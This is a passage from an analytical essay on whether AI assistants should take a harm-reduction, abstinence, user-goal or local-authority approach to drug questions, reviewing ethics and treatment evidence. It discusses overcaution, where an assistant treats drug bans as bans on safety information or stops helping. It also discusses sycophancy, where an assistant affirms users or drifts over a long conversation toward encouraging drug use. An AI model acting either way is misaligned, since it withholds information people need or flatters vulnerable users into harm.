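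Krieger draws on the philosopher Gregory Mellema, who describes three ways to become complicit in a harm. A person can contribute a key ingredient, make the harm more likely, or endorse it. Someone who sells a gun to a murderer has contributed a key ingredient, and it is no excuse that the murderer could have used a kitchen knife. Krieger argues that when a man overdoses with a clean needle from an exchange, the staff likewise bear some responsibility, even though he could have found another needle.

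If Krieger is right, supporters of a harm reduction default can't rebut the complicity objection by saying that people will use drugs anyway. That point may show that the help does more good than harm, but the helper still played a part.

Most warnings, however, do not help a person take drugs in the way that a needle does. Knowing the signs of an overdose, for example, may help someone rescue a person who has overdosed. Step-by-step help with preparing an injection is much closer to supplying a needle, and finding a seller is closer still. On this reasoning, the complicity argument supports refusing to facilitate drug use, which careful supporters of harm reduction also refuse to do. A warning could make use more likely if people took it as permission, but that objection depends on the same evidence as the permission argument.

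That leaves endorsement. Catholic theologians have worked out this part of the problem in unusual detail, because the Church has had to rule on real proposals. They distinguish formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which the helper doesn't. Formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation can be acceptable under several conditions, which Murray sets out:

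- The helper can't reasonably persuade the other person to stop.
- The act doesn't depend on the help.
- The helper keeps some distance from the act.
- There is a grave enough reason to help.
- The help doesn't lead other people into wrongdoing.

Bozza and Berger, two American critics whom Murray discusses, hold that anyone who helps set up an injecting room formally cooperates in the drug use there, even if they mean well. Murray answers that the staff also dress wounds, vaccinate people and encourage treatment, and plainly don't share their clients' aim of getting intoxicated.

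The Vatican considered the question after the Sisters of Charity, an order of nuns, announced plans in 1999 for an injecting room at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. Murray, who saw the unpublished ruling, reports that the Vatican's doctrinal office cleared the nuns of formal cooperation. The office objected to how close they would be to the drug use. According to Commonweal, it called this "extremely proximate material cooperation in the grave evil of drug abuse". It also worried that the public would misunderstand. The sisters, who had all felt some unease themselves according to Global Sisters Report, withdrew the plan.

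So even a ruling against the nuns accepted that they could help without endorsing drug use. A chatbot giving a warning is also much further from the drug use than a nurse in the same room. Murray doubts that distance should count for much, since that would make giving people needles to take away more acceptable than staying nearby to provide emergency care. A distance rule would be just as odd for assistants, because it would favour a general page about a drug over a specific warning to someone who has just said what they took.

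Moral philosophers have a separate explanation for why a warning isn't an endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) discusses the case of Professor Procrastinate, whom a student asks to review a paper. The best outcome is that the professor agrees and writes the review. The second best is that the professor declines and the student asks someone else. But if the professor agreed, the review would never get written, which is the worst outcome.

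Some philosophers, called possibilists, say the professor still ought to agree and write the review, because that is the best thing the professor can do. They can add a conditional duty to decline if the review won't get written. A friend who knows the professor well should advise declining, and can still believe that the professor ought to do better. Similarly, someone can advise a person not to be alone if they take a drug, and still believe that they ought not to take it.

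The analogy is imperfect because the friend knows what the professor will do, and an assistant rarely knows whether a user has made up their mind. But the friend has to recommend either agreeing or declining. An assistant can advise a user to abstain and also advise them on what to do if they don't, and the second piece of advice is useful only if the user ignores the first. Kleinig gives an example from the opposite side of politics. Some American Christians who object to IVF on religious grounds "adopt" leftover embryos because they think this is better than destroying them. Nobody would take this as approval of IVF. *Canada's highest court unchains injection drug users* quotes a Canadian judgment with a similar view of addiction, that society can't condone it but "cannot fail to manage it".

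Krieger responds by denying that the drug use in question is wrong. People with severe addictions mostly use to avoid unbearable withdrawal, which is not an immoral motive, and a prescribed supply removes many of the worst consequences. Krieger also argues that healthcare already helps people whose choices damage their health. Doctors prescribe statins to patients who won't change their diet, and antibiotics to sex workers who will go back to work sooner as a result.

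The medical examples apply fairly well to warnings, but the rest of the defence applies only to addicted patients under medical supervision, not to an adult who plans to take an illegal party drug this weekend. To defend harm reduction for that person, its supporters must either argue that recreational use isn't wrong or rely on the difference between giving a warning and supplying a needle. The second argument is easier to defend, since people who disagree about the morality of drugs can still accept it.

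### Managing a risk the adviser cannot see

Krieger's defence of safer supply also gives a good reason for an assistant to be cautious. Krieger supports it only after a doctor has formally diagnosed the patient and carefully weighed the risks, and only when other treatments have failed. The doctor must then keep monitoring the patient, because people may increase their use or top up the prescription with street drugs. The doctor can check for this with urine tests where possible. Krieger says nobody can make an evidence-based judgement about the right treatment without a diagnosis.

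An assistant has only the user's account to go on, so it can't apply the safeguards doctors use when managing someone's drug use. Chatbots also make mistakes about drugs. A critic can reasonably say that if a trained doctor needs these safeguards, software without them shouldn't try to do the same job. Advising someone not to take a pill also has the advantage of usually being right whatever the pill contains.

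This objection is strong against personal plans, such as a schedule for cutting down, but weak against general warnings, which apply to anyone. Krieger acknowledges that doctors also depend heavily on what patients tell them, and patients tell them more when they don't expect punishment. *Harm Reduction in Inpatient Hospital Settings* (2025) describes abstinence as the preferred policy for inpatients and lists withdrawal and secret drug use among the policy's difficulties. A user who learns that an assistant stops helping when drugs come up may likewise leave out their drug use when asking about chest pain.

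Abstinence also carries risks that an assistant can't observe. Someone who has been drinking heavily every day can have seizures or die after stopping suddenly. The same is true of benzodiazepines, sedatives such as Valium. If such a person asks whether to quit tonight, a plain "yes" could be more dangerous than many answers about safer use. An assistant with an abstinence default would need to tell them to get medical help before they stop, and to explain which withdrawal symptoms are an emergency.

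## The case for following the user's goal or local authority instead

An AI company could also let someone else set the aim instead of choosing a tradition itself. It could leave the aim to the user, so that the assistant helps people stop if they want to and otherwise helps them stay alive. Or it could defer to whoever holds legitimate authority, which might be the law where the user lives, the relevant profession or the deployer.

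### Where the user-goal position comes from

This position draws most heavily on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that the psychologist William Miller introduced in 1983 and developed with Stephen Rollnick. *Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rollnick, 2023) defines the method as a way of talking with people about change that strengthens their own motivation. It assumes that most people with a drug or alcohol problem already know the risks and have mixed feelings about stopping. If a counsellor argues for stopping, the client tends to argue for continuing.

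SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from the US agency for substance use and mental health services, explains the technique. The counsellor asks open questions, such as what worries the client about their drinking, and follows each with two or three reflections. A reflection can rephrase what the client said or guess at what they meant. If a client says they drink because they are lonely, the counsellor might suggest that they find it hard to make friends, then wait to hear whether that is right. The counsellor asks for more when the client gives a reason to change ("change talk"), and acknowledges reasons not to change ("sustain talk") without arguing.

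The counsellor also asks permission before setting a goal. In one of the manual's examples, a woman who drinks until she falls asleep says she needs to stop completely for a while. The counsellor proposes stopping as the goal only after she says this, then asks whether that is okay and waits for an answer. The counsellor tells another client, who isn't interested in giving up completely, that nobody else can make that decision.

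The position's other source is shared decision-making, which comes from general medicine. Friedrichs, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Patient Preferences and Shared Decision Making*, contrast it with a paternalistic model, in which the clinician decides, and an informed model, in which the patient decides alone. In shared decision-making, the clinician contributes medical evidence, the patient contributes goals and knowledge of their own life, and they decide together. *Patient-centered primary care for adults at high risk for AUDs* gives three reasons why this suits alcohol problems: no single treatment is generally better than the others, most patients don't want the standard one, and patients have to carry out any plan themselves.

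Patients' goals vary a lot. *Novel medications for problematic alcohol use* describes a trial of 1,383 recently abstinent people with alcohol dependence, of whom only 36.6% endorsed complete abstinence. According to *Service-level barriers to and facilitators of accessibility to treatment*, a review of research on alcohol services, some people stay away from programmes that insist on abstinence, while some who want abstinence feel that programmes that also accept non-abstinence goals enable drinking. An assistant can avoid this conflict because it talks to each person separately.

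### Less neutral than it looks

Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, rejects the view that motivational interviewing is a neutral path between harm reduction and abstinence. Miller would carefully avoid influencing a client who is deciding whether to have children, but would try to steer a man away from injecting a very dangerous mixture of drugs, while accepting that the decision is his. When the counsellor wants to stay neutral, Miller recommends a different technique, which gives equal attention to the reasons on each side. *The effectiveness of abstinence‐based and harm reduction‐based interventions* also places motivational interviewing on one side, counting it as harm reduction unless a study states otherwise.

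A bigger difficulty for an assistant is that many users never state a goal. An adult who plans to take a party drug at the weekend and asks what to watch for hasn't said whether they would like to use less. A counsellor usually has an hour to find out, while an assistant may get only one message. It can ask, but someone whose friend won't wake up needs the answer first.

When the user's goal is unknown, the user-goal position defaults to helping the person stay alive, as harm reduction recommends. A supporter of abstinence could fairly object that this is just harm reduction, delivered more politely to people who want to quit. The objection is mostly right, but the user-goal position differs from harm reduction when someone four months sober asks about having two beers. If that person's goal is not to drink, the assistant should support that goal and not raise moderate drinking as an option.

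### What the trials found

Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol* pools 93 trials with 22,776 participants. Compared with no treatment, motivational interviewing reduced substance use by 0.48 standard deviations straight after the sessions and by 0.20 at short-term follow-up. An effect of 0.20 means roughly 58% of people who got the counselling used less than the average person who didn't. The reviewers found no clear difference at long-term follow-up. They rated 69 of the trials at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

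Motivational interviewing made little or no difference compared with usual treatment, which included advice to stop. So the trials don't show whether drawing out people's own reasons works better or worse than telling them to quit. For an assistant, the comparison with no treatment probably matters more, because most people with an addiction aren't getting any. But the trials tested trained counsellors who met clients face to face.

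The evidence for giving people the treatment they prefer is similarly modest. Friedrichs and colleagues found three studies in which it reduced substance use, but most of the studies they reviewed found no significant effect. Ingesson-Hammarberg, Jayaram-Lindström and Hammarberg (2024), in *Predictors of treatment outcome for individuals with alcohol use disorder*, followed 250 people in Stockholm who wanted to control their drinking. Training in self-control produced better results than a therapy derived from motivational interviewing. So once someone has a goal, practical help reaching it may do more good than further discussion of their motives.

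Chatbots can imitate motivational interviewing well. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), 106 smokers talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o. A week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10, but their readiness to quit had not changed significantly. The study had no control group, and the smokers may have wanted to please the researchers, who paid them.

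*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with an addiction psychiatrist on transcripts of 34 real sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of them and the psychiatrist on 7. The scores measured how closely each reply followed motivational interviewing, not whether any patient would have drunk less.

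### Whether addiction impairs the choice

A goal deserves deference only if it is the person's own. On the compulsion account, an addicted person's goal of continuing to use is not. *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) repeats William James's story of an alcoholic who said he would walk through cannon fire to reach a keg of rum. If addiction is like that, a user's wish not to stop is a symptom of the illness and doesn't deserve the assistant's deference.

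In *Addiction and Choice*, Heyman (2013) argues that the evidence supports the opposite view. In a large US survey, half of the people who had ever been dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at a clinically significant level within four years, compared with six years for cannabis and sixteen for alcohol. Most people dependent on an illegal drug had quit by about age 30, usually without professional help, and they gave ordinary reasons such as money, legal trouble and their family's respect. Surveys can miss people who died or were hard to reach. Heyman thinks there were too few of them to change the conclusion, but the data predate the spread of illicit fentanyl, which kills many people before they have had time to quit.

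Heyman uses hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to value a reward much more as it gets close, to explain why people keep making a choice they regret. A standard formula divides a reward's value by one plus a constant times the delay. Suppose a drink is worth 10, a clear head five hours later is worth 30, and the constant is 1 per hour. Ten hours before the drink, the drink counts for 10/11, or about 0.9, and the clear head for 30/16, or about 1.9, so the person plans to stay sober. When the drink is in front of them, it counts for 10 and the clear head for only 30/6, or 5, so they drink.

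The philosopher Hanna Pickard also rejects the view that addicted people are compelled to use drugs. *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* cites treatments that offer small prizes for clean urine samples, which get more people to abstain than standard counselling does. Pickard said in Biomedical Odyssey's *Responsibility Without Blame* (2019) that cravings can still be strong and quitting hard. In an interview with Winsby, Pickard said that patients who believe they have no choice lose the sense that they can change. An assistant that treated users as incapable of choosing could therefore make it harder for them to stop.

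The disease and choice views of addiction have more in common than they seem to. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* defends the disease view but accepts that addiction impairs people's capacity to choose without destroying it, and describes their preferences as unstable. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that people choose drugs for their expected value, which low mood and withdrawal increase. The dispute continues, and Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, defends an account in which habit turns into compulsion. But if unstable preferences are the main problem, an assistant can respect a person's choice by following the goal they hold on most days rather than one they announce during a craving.

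That doesn't help with people who steadily want to keep using, whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "willing addicts". Foddy and Savulescu regard their drug use as an autonomous choice, driven by a strong but normal desire for pleasure. Henden disagrees in *Addiction and autonomy* (2023). Some people take drugs to cope with emotions they can't otherwise manage, and Henden argues that their values can gradually come to centre on that relief. They then sincerely endorse their drug use, but partly because of their addiction.

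Henden's argument is limited to severe addiction, where it may well be right. But impaired autonomy, like an inability to moderate, is no reason to withhold warnings. It is better seen as a reason to bring up stopping now and then, even with someone who says they aren't interested.

### When the assistant agrees too easily

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The experiments concerned personal conflicts, and newer models may be less sycophantic. But companies still have a commercial incentive to make models that flatter users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026)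 reports that people rate sycophantic answers as higher in quality and are more willing to return to the models that give them.

Sycophancy is a particular problem for the user-goal position because a good reflection of what someone has said sounds so much like agreement. "You don't think abstinence would work for you right now" is a textbook reply to someone who doesn't plan to quit. A counsellor says it to show understanding, and SAMHSA tells counsellors that acceptance need not mean approval. A user could easily take the same sentence from an assistant as independent support for their view.

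Miller's account of why the method works also explains how it could go wrong. People who argue for a position without feeling pushed tend to move towards it, so a counsellor draws out the client's own arguments for change. An assistant that warmly reflected every reason a person gave for using would tend to move them towards using. Miller thinks counsellors can make this mistake without noticing, and cites an analysis of transcripts in which Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, unknowingly responded more favourably to some kinds of client statement than to others.

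Long conversations add to the risk. Assistants usually let a user's newest instruction replace an older one, which is sensible when someone changes their holiday plans. But if a person says on Monday that they want to stop drinking and on Friday night that they have changed their mind, the Friday message may be a considered decision or a craving. The assistant could remind them of what they said on Monday and ask what has changed, but only if it remembers that conversation. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes how, in conversations with users who were losing touch with reality, ordinary emotional support slid into endorsement of their beliefs. An assistant giving sympathetic replies could similarly move, little by little, from warning someone about a drug to encouraging them to use it.

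The chatbot studies don't establish how serious this is. Jha and colleagues showed the models conversations written by humans, and no model saw its own earlier replies, so the test could not detect drift. Ali and colleagues had a second model check each of the chatbot's replies for anything harmful, including a suggestion to smoke, and replace it if necessary. That should catch a single bad reply, but is less likely to catch a series of replies that are each acceptable but together amount to permission.

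### Deferring to local authority

Miller also describes a test that can be used to argue for the second position. The psychologist Terri Moyers's "waitress test" asks counsellors to imagine a hard-working waitress whose taxes help pay their salary, and to consider whether she would be content for them to have no opinion about this client's behaviour. Miller adds that a counsellor in an addiction treatment centre is expected to steer a client away from dangerous drug use. On this view, the people who pay for the advice and are accountable for it should have some say in its direction.

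Accountability is probably the best argument for deference. Voters can remove a legislator, and a professional body can discipline a member who gives reckless advice. Nobody elected the staff of an AI company, yet the default they choose would reach hundreds of millions of people. Deference also makes an assistant more predictable for deployers. A recovery service needs to know that its assistant won't suggest moderate drinking to clients whose counsellors are helping them abstain.

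Humility is another reason to defer to the user or local authority. Supporters of harm reduction and of abstinence disagree partly about what counts as success, and an AI company in San Francisco has no special insight into that. If it picks one answer for every country, it may also override differences that communities have good reasons to keep. Deferring is also a value judgement, but it leaves more room for other people's judgements.

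These arguments depend on the authority deserving its position. A government that nobody can vote out offers little accountability. A deployer's authority is strongest when users have chosen its service for its approach, such as a recovery app, but then deferring to the deployer mostly means deferring to the user's goal. An alcohol delivery company that deploys an assistant has a financial interest in the answer to "should I cut down?", so it is hard to see why its preference should count.

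Authorities also conflict, as British government advisers and the US Congress did over needle exchange in 1988. They can conflict within one country too. Before the ruling in *Conant v. Walters*, California let patients use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation, while the federal government threatened to punish doctors who recommended it. An assistant told to follow the law, the profession and the deployer would have needed to know how to rank the three, and which government's law came first.

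Often the law doesn't settle which norm an assistant should follow. Most drug laws cover possession and supply, and a ban on owning a drug doesn't determine whether someone may explain the signs of an overdose. An assistant that treated a ban on the drug as a ban on information about it would be adding a restriction that legislators hadn't passed.

Even a clear law is hard to apply when the assistant doesn't know where the user is. People travel, and some hide their location. Users who have just mentioned an illegal drug are likely to end the conversation if the assistant asks which country they are in. If the assistant assumed the strictest law whenever it was unsure, the harshest government would in effect set the policy for many people who don't live under it.

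The most serious problem with deferring to local authority is that some laws suppress information people need to stay alive. In 2012 Russia's drug control agency ordered the closure of a website run by the Andrey Rylkov Foundation, a Moscow health charity, over material about methadone, which Russia bans as a treatment. A company may have to obey such an order or leave the country, but that doesn't mean it should accept the order as its own view of good advice or apply it where it isn't required to.

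The humility argument doesn't justify withholding safety information either. It supports deference on contested values, such as whether a person on methadone counts as recovered or how firmly to recommend abstinence. But it is a fact that opioids can stop a person's breathing, and neither tradition wants someone to die because they didn't know it.

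## Which approach leaves people healthier

Advocates of both approaches want people to survive and stay well, so evidence on deaths and illness can settle part of their dispute. Which side it favours depends on the substance. People dependent on opioids are much less likely to die while they take methadone or buprenorphine, whereas the best-tested treatment for dependence on cocaine or methamphetamine rewards patients for abstaining. The evidence on alcohol is mixed. For smokers, using a less harmful source of nicotine is also one of the better ways to give up cigarettes.

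Nearly all of this research compares particular treatments, not the two norms. A trial of methadone, for example, tests the medicine together with the clinic that supplies it and the staff who notice when a patient stops coming, none of which an AI assistant can offer.

### Opioids: deaths in and out of treatment

*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) pooled 19 cohort studies of 122,885 people treated with methadone and 15,831 treated with buprenorphine. It compared death rates during treatment with death rates after people left. The rates are per 1,000 person-years, so 1,000 people followed for one year count the same as 500 followed for two.

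| Deaths per 1,000 person-years | In treatment | Out of treatment | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methadone, all causes | 11.3 | 36.1 | 24.9 (13.6 to 36.1) |
| Methadone, overdose only | 2.6 | 12.7 | 10.0 (2.6 to 17.4) |
| Buprenorphine, all causes | 4.3 | 9.5 | 5.2 (−1.0 to 11.4) |

At these rates, about 11 in 1,000 people would die during a year on methadone, and about 36 during a year off it. If treatment caused the whole difference, treating 40 people with methadone for a year would prevent about one death. The estimate for buprenorphine is less certain because it comes from only three cohorts, two of them Australian.

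The gap of 25 deaths is probably too high for a typical patient, since some of the cohorts mostly enrolled injectors with HIV, who died at very high rates. Sordo and colleagues also pooled a handful of recent methadone cohorts, excluding one such cohort. In this analysis, people settled on methadone died at a rate of 5.8 per 1,000 person-years. The rate was 32.1 in the first four weeks after leaving treatment and 13.5 after that. Over the year after leaving, that is about 15 deaths per 1,000 people (32.1 × 4/52 + 13.5 × 48/52), compared with about 6 for people who stay. This smaller gap of 9 is one extra death for roughly every 110 people who leave.

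Santo, Clark and colleagues (2021) analysed 36 cohorts with 749,634 participants in *Association of opioid agonist treatment with all-cause mortality*. The death rate during opioid agonist treatment was 0.47 times the rate outside it (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.53). Suicides and deaths from heart disease were also less common during treatment.

Deaths from cancer were also 28% lower among people in methadone treatment. Methadone has no obvious way of preventing cancer, so this suggests that people who stay in treatment are healthier or better cared for in other ways. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* gives figures from New South Wales that also suggest this. Among people with opioid problems, the death rate was 4.3 per 1,000 person-years during counselling and 10.7 afterwards, a bigger relative gap than for agonist treatment (8.4 and 12.1). Only eight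 people died during counselling, so the comparison is rough, but some of the apparent benefit of treatment seems to come from who stays in it.

Differences between patients probably don't explain the whole gap in death rates in the methadone cohorts. When researchers adjusted for recorded differences such as age and severity of drug use, the gap stayed the same or grew. It is also widest for overdose, the cause of death that treatment should affect most. Drug and Alcohol Findings reports that in a national study of about 152,000 people treated for opioid dependence in England, the risk of a fatal overdose during treatment was lowest for patients prescribed methadone or a similar medicine.

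In a small randomised trial in Sweden in 2003, Johan Kakko and colleagues gave 20 heroin users daily buprenorphine for a year and another 20 a six-day course followed by a placebo. Both groups received counselling. After a year, 75% of the first group and none of the second were still in treatment. Four people in the second group had died, so few ethics committees would now approve a larger version of the trial.

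*The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review that grades evidence strictly, repeats the cohort figures from Sordo and colleagues but rates their certainty as very low because the studies were not randomised. A reader who saw only that rating would underestimate how consistently the cohorts agree.

It is less clear whether results from the heroin era still apply. *Duration of Methadone and Buprenorphine-Naloxone Treatment* notes that most of the research involved heroin or prescription opioids, and that some Canadian patients and clinicians think the medicines work less well against fentanyl. Scottish data suggest that treatment still protects people when the drug supply worsens, though they don't address fentanyl in particular. *Cohort Profile* (Barnsdale, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes records of 49,392 people who received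 agonist treatment in Scotland. The rate of drug-related deaths in this group more than tripled, from 6.4 per 1,000 person-years in 2011–12 to 21.5 in 2019–20. The risk rose for people in treatment too, but on average it was 70% lower than for those who had left.

### Detoxification and lost tolerance

Craving often outlasts the tolerance that people lose during detoxification, so going back to an old habit can kill them.

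In *Loss of tolerance and overdose mortality after inpatient opiate detoxification* (2003), John Strang and colleagues followed 137 patients in England. Three died of an overdose within four months of leaving, and all three were among the 37 who had completed the programme. Staff would have counted those 37 patients as successes, yet they had lost the most tolerance. Three deaths are too few to prove much, but loss of tolerance as an explanation fits what pharmacologists know about opioids.

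A much larger Canadian study, *Admissions to publicly-funded residential treatment for opioid use disorder* (Rebić, Hamzat and colleagues, 2026), studied 7,729 people leaving residential programmes in Ontario, which require abstinence during the stay. Within 28 days of leaving, 1.4% had an overdose that killed them or took them to hospital. The share was 2.0% among people who chose to leave early and 2.8% among those whom the programme discharged early.

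Strang found the highest risk among patients who finished treatment, while the Ontario study found it among those who didn't. People discharged early are probably more likely to be using already, and some of those who stay to the end have a home and a family to return to. The Ontario figures can't separate these influences from the effect of discharge. They do suggest that staff who expel people for using should worry about what happens to them in the following weeks. After about 30% of the Ontario stays, the person was on an agonist medicine within a week. The share was 3.9% among those who had not been taking one before admission.

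Prison removes tolerance in a similar way. *Opioid-related treatment, interventions, and outcomes among incarcerated persons* describes a study of 12,260 people. In the four weeks after release, prisoners who had received agonist treatment died at a rate of 9.3 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 36.7 for those who hadn't.

Naltrexone, a medicine that blocks opioids, fits the abstinence norm better because it is not an opioid itself. But it doesn't maintain tolerance to opioids. *Medications for opioid use disorder during incarceration and post-release outcomes* found that all the overdoses in the naltrexone studies it reviewed happened after people stopped taking the drug.

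Short courses of buprenorphine also do badly. *Buprenorphine-Naloxone for Opioid Use Disorder* cites an American trial in people dependent on prescription opioids, in which 7% did well after tapering off the medicine and 49% did well while staying on it. The 49% figure comes from a later phase of the trial, for people who had failed the short taper, rather than from a randomised comparison group. When these people also stopped the medicine, their success rate fell to about 9%, so tapering seems to have been the problem both times.

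Some people quit opioids permanently, as Heyman's survey data showed for illegal drugs in general, and detoxification can be part of how they do it. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, which followed Australian heroin users for 18 to 20 years, linked detoxification to poorer long-term outcomes and describes it as a way into further treatment, not a treatment in itself. An assistant that encourages someone to detoxify should therefore mention lost tolerance and long-term medication in the same answer. It should be very reluctant to suggest that someone stable on methadone isn't properly abstinent and ought to come off it.

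### Services for people who are still using

The evidence that needle exchange prevents infection is stronger for HIV than for hepatitis C, which spreads more easily through shared equipment. Esther Aspinall and colleagues (2014) pooled ten studies and found 34% fewer new HIV infections among people who used needle programmes, with a confidence interval from 57% fewer to 1% more. In the better studies the reduction was 58%. For hepatitis C, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lucy Platt and colleagues found that opioid agonist treatment halved the risk of infection. Needle programmes alone had an unclear effect overall, though high-coverage programmes in Europe were linked to a lower risk. Combining needle programmes with agonist treatment cut the risk by about three quarters.

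Naloxone works within minutes, but it is less certain whether giving it to the public saves lives across a whole town. Alexander Walley and colleagues (2013) studied 19 Massachusetts communities as they introduced a programme that trained drug users, relatives and others to recognise an overdose, call for help and give naloxone as a nasal spray. Compared with places and years in which nobody had enrolled, the rate of fatal opioid overdoses was 27% lower where enrolment was low and 46% lower where it was high. The communities were not randomised, and those with high enrolment may also have taken other measures that reduced deaths.

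Supervised consumption rooms, where staff watch for overdoses, are harder to study because there are so few. Brandon Marshall and colleagues (2011) found that after Vancouver opened one in 2003, fatal overdoses fell by 35% within 500 metres of it and by 9% in the rest of the city. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one site and was measured over only about two years.

The most ambitious test of these measures as a package found no clear benefit. The HEALing Communities Study randomised 67 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, 34 to receive the programme first and 33 to wait. *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* puts their combined population at 8.2 million. According to *Reach of Community-Selected Strategies to Reduce Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths*, local coalitions chose from a list of proven practices,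 and publicity campaigns tried to reduce stigma and increase demand for treatment. The two groups started with similar rates of opioid overdose deaths, 39.9 and 41.0 per 100,000 adults.

The main results came out in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024. During the comparison year, the death rate was 47.2 per 100,000 in the communities with the programme and 51.7 in the others. The adjusted ratio of the death rates was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.09, so the results are compatible with anything from 24% fewer deaths under the programme to 9% more.

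The trial ran during the pandemic, while fentanyl was spreading, and the communities had started only 38% of their eventual strategies when the comparison year began. It therefore provides little evidence about whether naloxone or methadone works for the person who gets it. It is better evidence of how hard it is to get effective measures to enough people in a year or two, even with a large budget. That difficulty is a reason to doubt that an assistant could lower a country's overdose deaths by mentioning naloxone.

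### Alcohol: twelve steps, controlled drinking and partial success

Abstinence has a stronger record for alcohol. In 2020, John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri published a Cochrane review of Alcoholics Anonymous and other twelve-step programmes, covering 27 studies with 10,565 participants. Many of the studies tested twelve-step facilitation, in which a therapist encourages patients to attend AA and work through its early steps. In the two trials that gave the most reliable comparison, with 1,936 participants, about 42% of patients who received twelve-step facilitation were continuously abstinent at one year, compared with about 35% of those who received another treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42).

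There is now good evidence for AA, which critics used to say it lacked. In the review, twelve-step programs did clearly better than the comparison treatments at producing complete abstinence, but the treatments performed about equally on how much people drank on the days when they drank and on the problems that drinking caused. Whether the twelve steps come out ahead therefore depends on whether one judges by abstinence or by harm. The comparison treatments often aimed at abstinence too, so the review mostly shows which route to abstinence works best, not whether abstinence is a better aim than moderation.

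The best-known attempt to test this led to a bitter dispute. In 1970, the psychologists Mark and Linda Sobell began a trial with male alcoholic patients at Patton State Hospital in California. Staff judged 40 of the men suitable for learning to control their drinking. The Sobells randomly assigned 20 of them to a behavioural programme that taught moderation, partly through supervised practice in a mock bar, and the other 20 to the hospital's usual treatment, which aimed at abstinence. They reported that in the second year after discharge, the men taught moderation functioned well on 85% of days, meaning that they drank nothing or kept within limits, compared with 42% for the other group.

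Mary Pendery, Irving Maltzman and L. Jolyon West later traced the same 20 men and reported in Science (*Controlled drinking by alcoholics?*, 1982) that only one had kept up controlled drinking over about ten years. Eight were still drinking excessively, six had given up on moderation and become abstinent, four had died of alcohol-related causes and one was missing. Maltzman accused the Sobells of fraud, and the story reached national television.

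Pendery and colleagues had left out the other 20 men. The Sobells found that six of those men had died over a similar period. An inquiry set up by the Sobells' employer in Toronto cleared them of fraud. With four deaths in one group and six in the other, nobody can say which treatment was safer. The long follow-up is good evidence that most men with alcohol problems this severe won't drink moderately for ten years, even after training, but it provides no evidence that telling them to abstain would have worked better.

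The US drug regulator, the FDA, has since become more willing to count partial success. Its earlier guidance accepted either abstinence or "no heavy drinking days" as a trial outcome, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation. In February 2025, it added a third option for trials of medicines in adults with moderate to severe alcohol use disorder, which is lowering a person's drinking by two of the World Health Organization's risk levels (FDA, 2025). *FDA endorses drinking reductions as valid clinical endpoint in Alcohol Use Disorder* (Carr, 2025) describes these levels as a five-category scale of consumption linked to physical and social harm.

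The researchers who applied to the FDA for the change argued that moving from very high to more moderate drinking can reduce deaths and disease, that most patients prefer to cut down, and that European regulators already accepted the same measure. Patients' preferences matter for treatment as well as for trials. *Reductions in world health organization risk drinking levels* (2025) says most people with alcohol use disorder don't seek treatment because abstinence isn't their goal. That probably overstates one reason, since shame, cost and not seeing a problem also keep people away. But a treatment can't help people who avoid it, even if it works well for those who attend.

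The new endpoint is a good reason for an assistant to treat a large reduction in drinking as a real gain in health. It doesn't show that moderation is a better aim than abstinence, because anyone who quits from a medium level or above also drops at least two levels and counts as a success. People who manage to cut down may also have had milder problems to start with.

### Stimulants: paying people to abstain

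No medicine treats cocaine or methamphetamine addiction as well as methadone treats heroin addiction. The treatment with the best evidence is contingency management, which rewards abstinence. Patients give urine samples two or three times a week. Each sample that tests negative for stimulants earns a voucher or a chance to draw a prize, and the reward grows with each consecutive negative sample. After a positive or missed sample, the reward drops back to its starting level.

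Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) tested the prize version of contingency management with 415 stimulant users at eight American community clinics. Of the patients who could win prizes, 19% abstained for all twelve weeks, compared with 5% of those who received only usual care. In 2018, Franco De Crescenzo and colleagues combined 50 trials of psychosocial treatments, with 6,943 participants. Contingency management worked best when combined with a programme that helps people build a rewarding life without drugs. The combination nearly tripled the odds of abstinence at the end of treatment, and the advantage was about as large at the longest follow-up. The confidence intervals were wide, though, and other reviews have found that the benefit of prizes alone shrinks a lot once the prizes stop.

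Abstinence and health are different outcomes, but they seem to go together here. In a 2025 study of American veterans with stimulant use disorder, Lara Coughlin and colleagues matched 1,481 who had received contingency management with 1,481 similar patients who hadn't. Those who had received it were 41% less likely to die within a year. However, the veterans were not randomised, and people who agree to come in twice a week for a urine test may be doing better anyway.

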